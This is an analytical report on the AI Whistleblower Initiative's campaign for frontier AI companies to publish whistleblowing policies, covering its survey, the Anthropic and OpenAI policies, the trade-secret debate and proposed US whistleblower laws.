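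Koch suggested that a falling share of anonymous reports may show growing trust, but it could also mean that people have become afraid to report at all. Suppose a company receives 40 reports one year, 28 of them anonymous, and 17 the next, 5 of them anonymous. The anonymous share has dropped from 70% to 29% because there are 23 fewer anonymous reports, while the number of people willing to give their names is still 12. No one could tell which explanation was right unless the company published the totals, and preferably a staff survey.

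AIWI stresses that the levels measure openness, not quality. A company could reach Level 2 by publishing figures that show widespread retaliation. Koch nevertheless called publication "a bit of a litmus test" of whether a company takes the matter seriously, because releasing a document that already exists takes almost no effort. It is a fairly weak test, since the first company to pass, OpenAI, had only recently stopped using equity to keep departing staff quiet.

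### A survey without a number of respondents

Koch also supported the campaign with a survey of people at frontier AI companies. He told The Cognitive Revolution in August 2025 that about half the respondents had low confidence in their ability to judge risks, and over 90% could not name a whistleblower support organisation. Of the respondents at companies that claimed to have an internal policy, 55% did not know it existed. None was confident that a government would understand a report or act on it, and all favoured publishing the policies.

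The team had sent separate links for each company through its network and directly to individuals. It collected no names or contact details. It later added a public call for responses, which was still open when Koch spoke.

Koch did not give the number of respondents, and AIWI has not published it. Eleven people would be enough to produce all of these results, since 10 of 11 is over 90% and 6 of 11 rounds to 55%, but the true number may be much higher. In a random sample of 11, a result of 55% is compatible with a true figure between about 23% and 83%. With 100 respondents, the range would narrow to roughly 45% to 65%.

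The respondents were also self-selected. People who answer a whistleblower group's survey probably care more than their colleagues about reporting channels, so the unanimous support for publication is weak evidence of what staff in general want. The same bias makes the finding about support organisations more believable, because if these respondents could not name one, their less interested colleagues are unlikely to be able to.

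AIWI has since opened a more formal survey, developed with Coventry University and approved by the university's ethics board. The survey screens out impostors with questions that only company insiders should be able to answer. AIWI promises to collect no metadata, yet lists monitoring "metadata on survey completion" among its checks. It should clarify this, since it is asking insiders to trust it. AIWI plans to publish a report on the results.

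### A legal threat and two policies

One company responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter, a formal demand that has no legal force unless a court backs it. Koch disclosed the letter in Transformer's December 2025 article *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. He said that AIWI had offered the company help before and after the launch, and that he remained comfortable with AIWI's legal position. He did not name the company because he was still trying to work with it. The Information mentioned the letter in January 2026, also without naming the company. The public evidence for the letter therefore comes from Koch, and its text and legal grounds are unknown.

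Anthropic published a partial whistleblowing policy in December 2025. It covers suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for the safety measures that increasingly capable models require. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes the reporting process. Employees can report anonymously through an outside provider's software, and apparently so can research partners and organisations that test models. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, then Jared Kaplan, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that officer.

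The policy does not cover other misconduct or breaches of the law, which Anthropic handles under policies it had not published. AIWI was also unsure of the legal basis for Anthropic's statement that the law protects these internal reports from retaliation. Both recipients are also senior executives, so an insider who distrusts the leadership may not feel safe with either.

But Anthropic did commit to monitoring compliance with the policy and to internal and external reviews. AIWI called it the first frontier AI company to make such a commitment publicly. Anthropic would reach Level 2 if it published the results regularly, but it had not promised to publish them.

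OpenAI (2026) replaced its three-page policy with a 13-page version dated 12 January. It covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. They can report anonymously through a hotline that the compliance team manages, and can go to an outside authority without telling OpenAI first. An appendix sets out additional rights in the EU and four other jurisdictions.

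AIWI had assessed OpenAI's old policy and sent the company 13 recommendations. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI judged that the new version addressed eight of them significantly or partially, including three of the five it considered critical. It welcomed the larger role for the compliance team, the separate category for AI safety concerns, and the deadlines, under which OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and give an update within 30 days.

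The last two improvements look smaller on a close reading of the policy. The deadlines appear in the procedure for misconduct. For AI safety concerns, OpenAI promises only to tell the person who raised them when its review has ended, and it states that this review is not a formal investigation. The review is meant to check whether the right decision-makers had enough information.

An employee might discover that a team released a model without completing its safety tests. If the team skipped them deliberately and against company policy, this counts as misconduct, and the employee can expect an investigation and an update within 30 days. If the tests were just inadequate, it counts as a safety concern, which has no deadline. The employee may not know which it was, and both could be equally dangerous.

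AIWI also found that OpenAI's promises against retaliation are not legally enforceable beyond what the law already requires, and that OpenAI does not report on how well the system performs or explain how to appeal. The policy omits several details that California's AI transparency law, SB 53, requires, such as monthly updates during an investigation. OpenAI may provide these in practice, but its staff cannot learn that from the policy.

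The other four companies have disclosed less. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute reported that Google's code of conduct listed reporting channels and prohibited retaliation, while Meta's referred to a whistleblower policy that the public could not access. xAI stated that its staff could warn government agencies of imminent threats to public safety. None of the three had a public whistleblower policy, and AIWI placed Mistral in the same group.

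AIWI's table still showed no published policy for these four companies in June 2026. It also still gave Anthropic a "No" at Level 1, although six months earlier AIWI had counted it among the companies with a published policy. The page was probably out of date, but AIWI may have decided that a partial policy was not enough.

### How much credit AIWI can claim

The campaign came before both policies, but so did other pressure on the companies. Koch acknowledged that, several weeks before the launch, the Future of Life Institute (2025) had sent out a questionnaire for its AI Safety Index in which it asked companies why their policies were private. Anthropic later told the institute that it planned to publish more.

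California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to give staff an anonymous internal channel and protects certain disclosures. AIWI praised Anthropic for publishing without regulatory pressure. That seems too generous, because the company published only weeks before the law took effect. OpenAI's new policy refers to SB 53 by name and mentions the California attorney general's hotline, so the law clearly influenced at least part of it.

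AIWI's strongest case for having influenced a company is OpenAI, because it sent its assessment to the company's leadership and discussed it with them. But OpenAI told AIWI that its revision was already under way. Eight of AIWI's recommendations match the final text, but AIWI had drawn on established standards and on the EU Whistleblowing Directive, which applies to OpenAI anyway. A competent lawyer working from the same sources would have proposed many of the same changes. AIWI may have improved the text, but only earlier drafts or a statement from OpenAI could show that it did.

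### Trade secrets and false confidence

Companies have mostly raised the trade-secret objection against whistleblower laws, not against publishing their policies. The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that the laws could expose trade secrets. But their positions vary by bill. According to Transformer, Anthropic openly supported SB 53, and no individual AI company openly opposed it.

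AIWI replies that a whistleblowing policy contains procedures and legal guarantees, which give a competitor nothing to copy. This argument is convincing for Level 1, and OpenAI's 13-page policy supports it. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) kept its ban on revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures, so it could publish the policy without giving up any secrecy.

The reply is weaker for Level 2. A summary of how a company resolved a safety complaint could reveal something about an unreleased model, and in a small team it could identify the person who complained. Publishing only totals would avoid most of these risks, but outsiders would learn less.

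A more serious objection is that a good policy may fail in practice. AIWI concedes this on its campaign page, where it lists informal retaliation, under-resourced investigations and managers who ignore the rules. It answers that outsiders can criticise a public policy, and that Level 2 figures would show whether the company follows it.

That helps in the long run, but an employee who reads a reassuring policy today may trust it too soon. Koch thought that OpenAI's 2024 policy read "pretty well" but still exposed people to risks they would not notice. For example, the US Supreme Court has ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act's ban on retaliation does not protect people who report only internally and not to the SEC. AIWI therefore campaigns for better internal channels while advising insiders to consult an independent lawyer before using those channels for a serious concern. The two positions are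 compatible because many people will report internally whatever AIWI advises.

### Lawyers, case studies and legislation

AIWI refers insiders to lawyers at specialist organisations such as the Signals Network and the Government Accountability Project, often at no cost. To show why early advice matters, Koch cited a Google employee who raised concerns about research misconduct and happened to use the word "fraud" in internal emails, which later helped to secure legal protection. The employee found a suitable lawyer only through a friend.

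Referral also helps insiders whose questions involve confidential details, which Third Opinion cannot handle. Koch said that AIWI can put the same technical experts in touch with an insider's lawyer where the law permits, so that legal privilege covers the discussion. AIWI also offers grants towards legal costs and has supplied secure devices to people at risk. It has not published how many people it has referred or funded.

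AIWI's newsletter, INSIDE AI, covers news and policy for insiders, according to the organization's *Research and News*. In 2026 AIWI published case studies of people who had spoken out, 6 of them named and 16 anonymous. It concluded that anonymous reporting, often through journalists, was now far outpacing public disclosure. This is plausible, but the number of anonymous cases is uncertain because one source may appear in several news stories.

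In Europe, AIWI pressed for a central reporting channel at the EU's AI Office, since national offices would struggle with technical cases. The EU launched one in November 2025. Koch had contributed expertise, though senior figures behind the EU's code of practice for AI models had also called for one.

*AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for lawmakers, mainly in the United States, is AIWI's most detailed legal work. Abra Ganz is head of AI policy at Pour Demain, one of the campaign's supporters. The guide's central recommendation is to protect people who report a danger to public health or safety even if nobody has broken a law. Many existing statutes protect only reports of illegal conduct, so they are little help to someone reporting a danger from AI that no law yet covers.

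Its other main recommendations are:

- **People:** Cover contractors, former employees, board members and outside evaluators. Protect safety researchers even when finding problems is their job, so that employers cannot argue that they were only doing their work.
- **Retaliation:** Presume that a dismissal or demotion within 90 days of a protected report is retaliation. Set fines as a share of revenue and make individual managers criminally liable.
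- **Contracts:** Invalidate confidentiality agreements that block protected reports, and ban compulsory arbitration.
- **Compensation:** Explicitly include lost equity, and let foreign workers stay in the country while they pursue a claim.
- **Authorities:** Give the agencies that receive reports access to technical experts, and set deadlines for their replies.

The point about equity is particularly relevant to AI companies. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data in which median pay for engineers at Anthropic is about $557,000 a year, 44% to 57% of it in equity. A remedy that replaced only the cash salary would leave such an engineer $245,000 to $317,000 a year short. Courts might award the equity too, but an employee deciding whether to speak up cannot count on it.

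The guide acknowledges that international best practice protects public disclosure in grave or urgent cases, but it does not recommend such protection for US law because it would be unprecedented there. Under its proposals, someone whose warning an agency ignored would still have no protected way to take it to the press.

In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) applied similar standards to three federal proposals that August. They considered the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, the strongest. It would cover warnings about any "substantial and specific" danger to national security or to the public's health or safety. California's SB 53 protects warnings about a danger only if it could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. A researcher who expected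 a model to injure 20 people could therefore be protected under the federal bill but not on that ground in California.

Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The amendment also covers contractors, and it had a better chance of a vote because Congress treats the defence bill as one it must pass. The third proposal, a draft called the Great American AI Act, also has whistleblower provisions.

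The article also shows how hard retaliation is to prove. OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Under the 90-day rule that Ganz and Koch recommend, OpenAI would have to prove its account if the law protected her objections.
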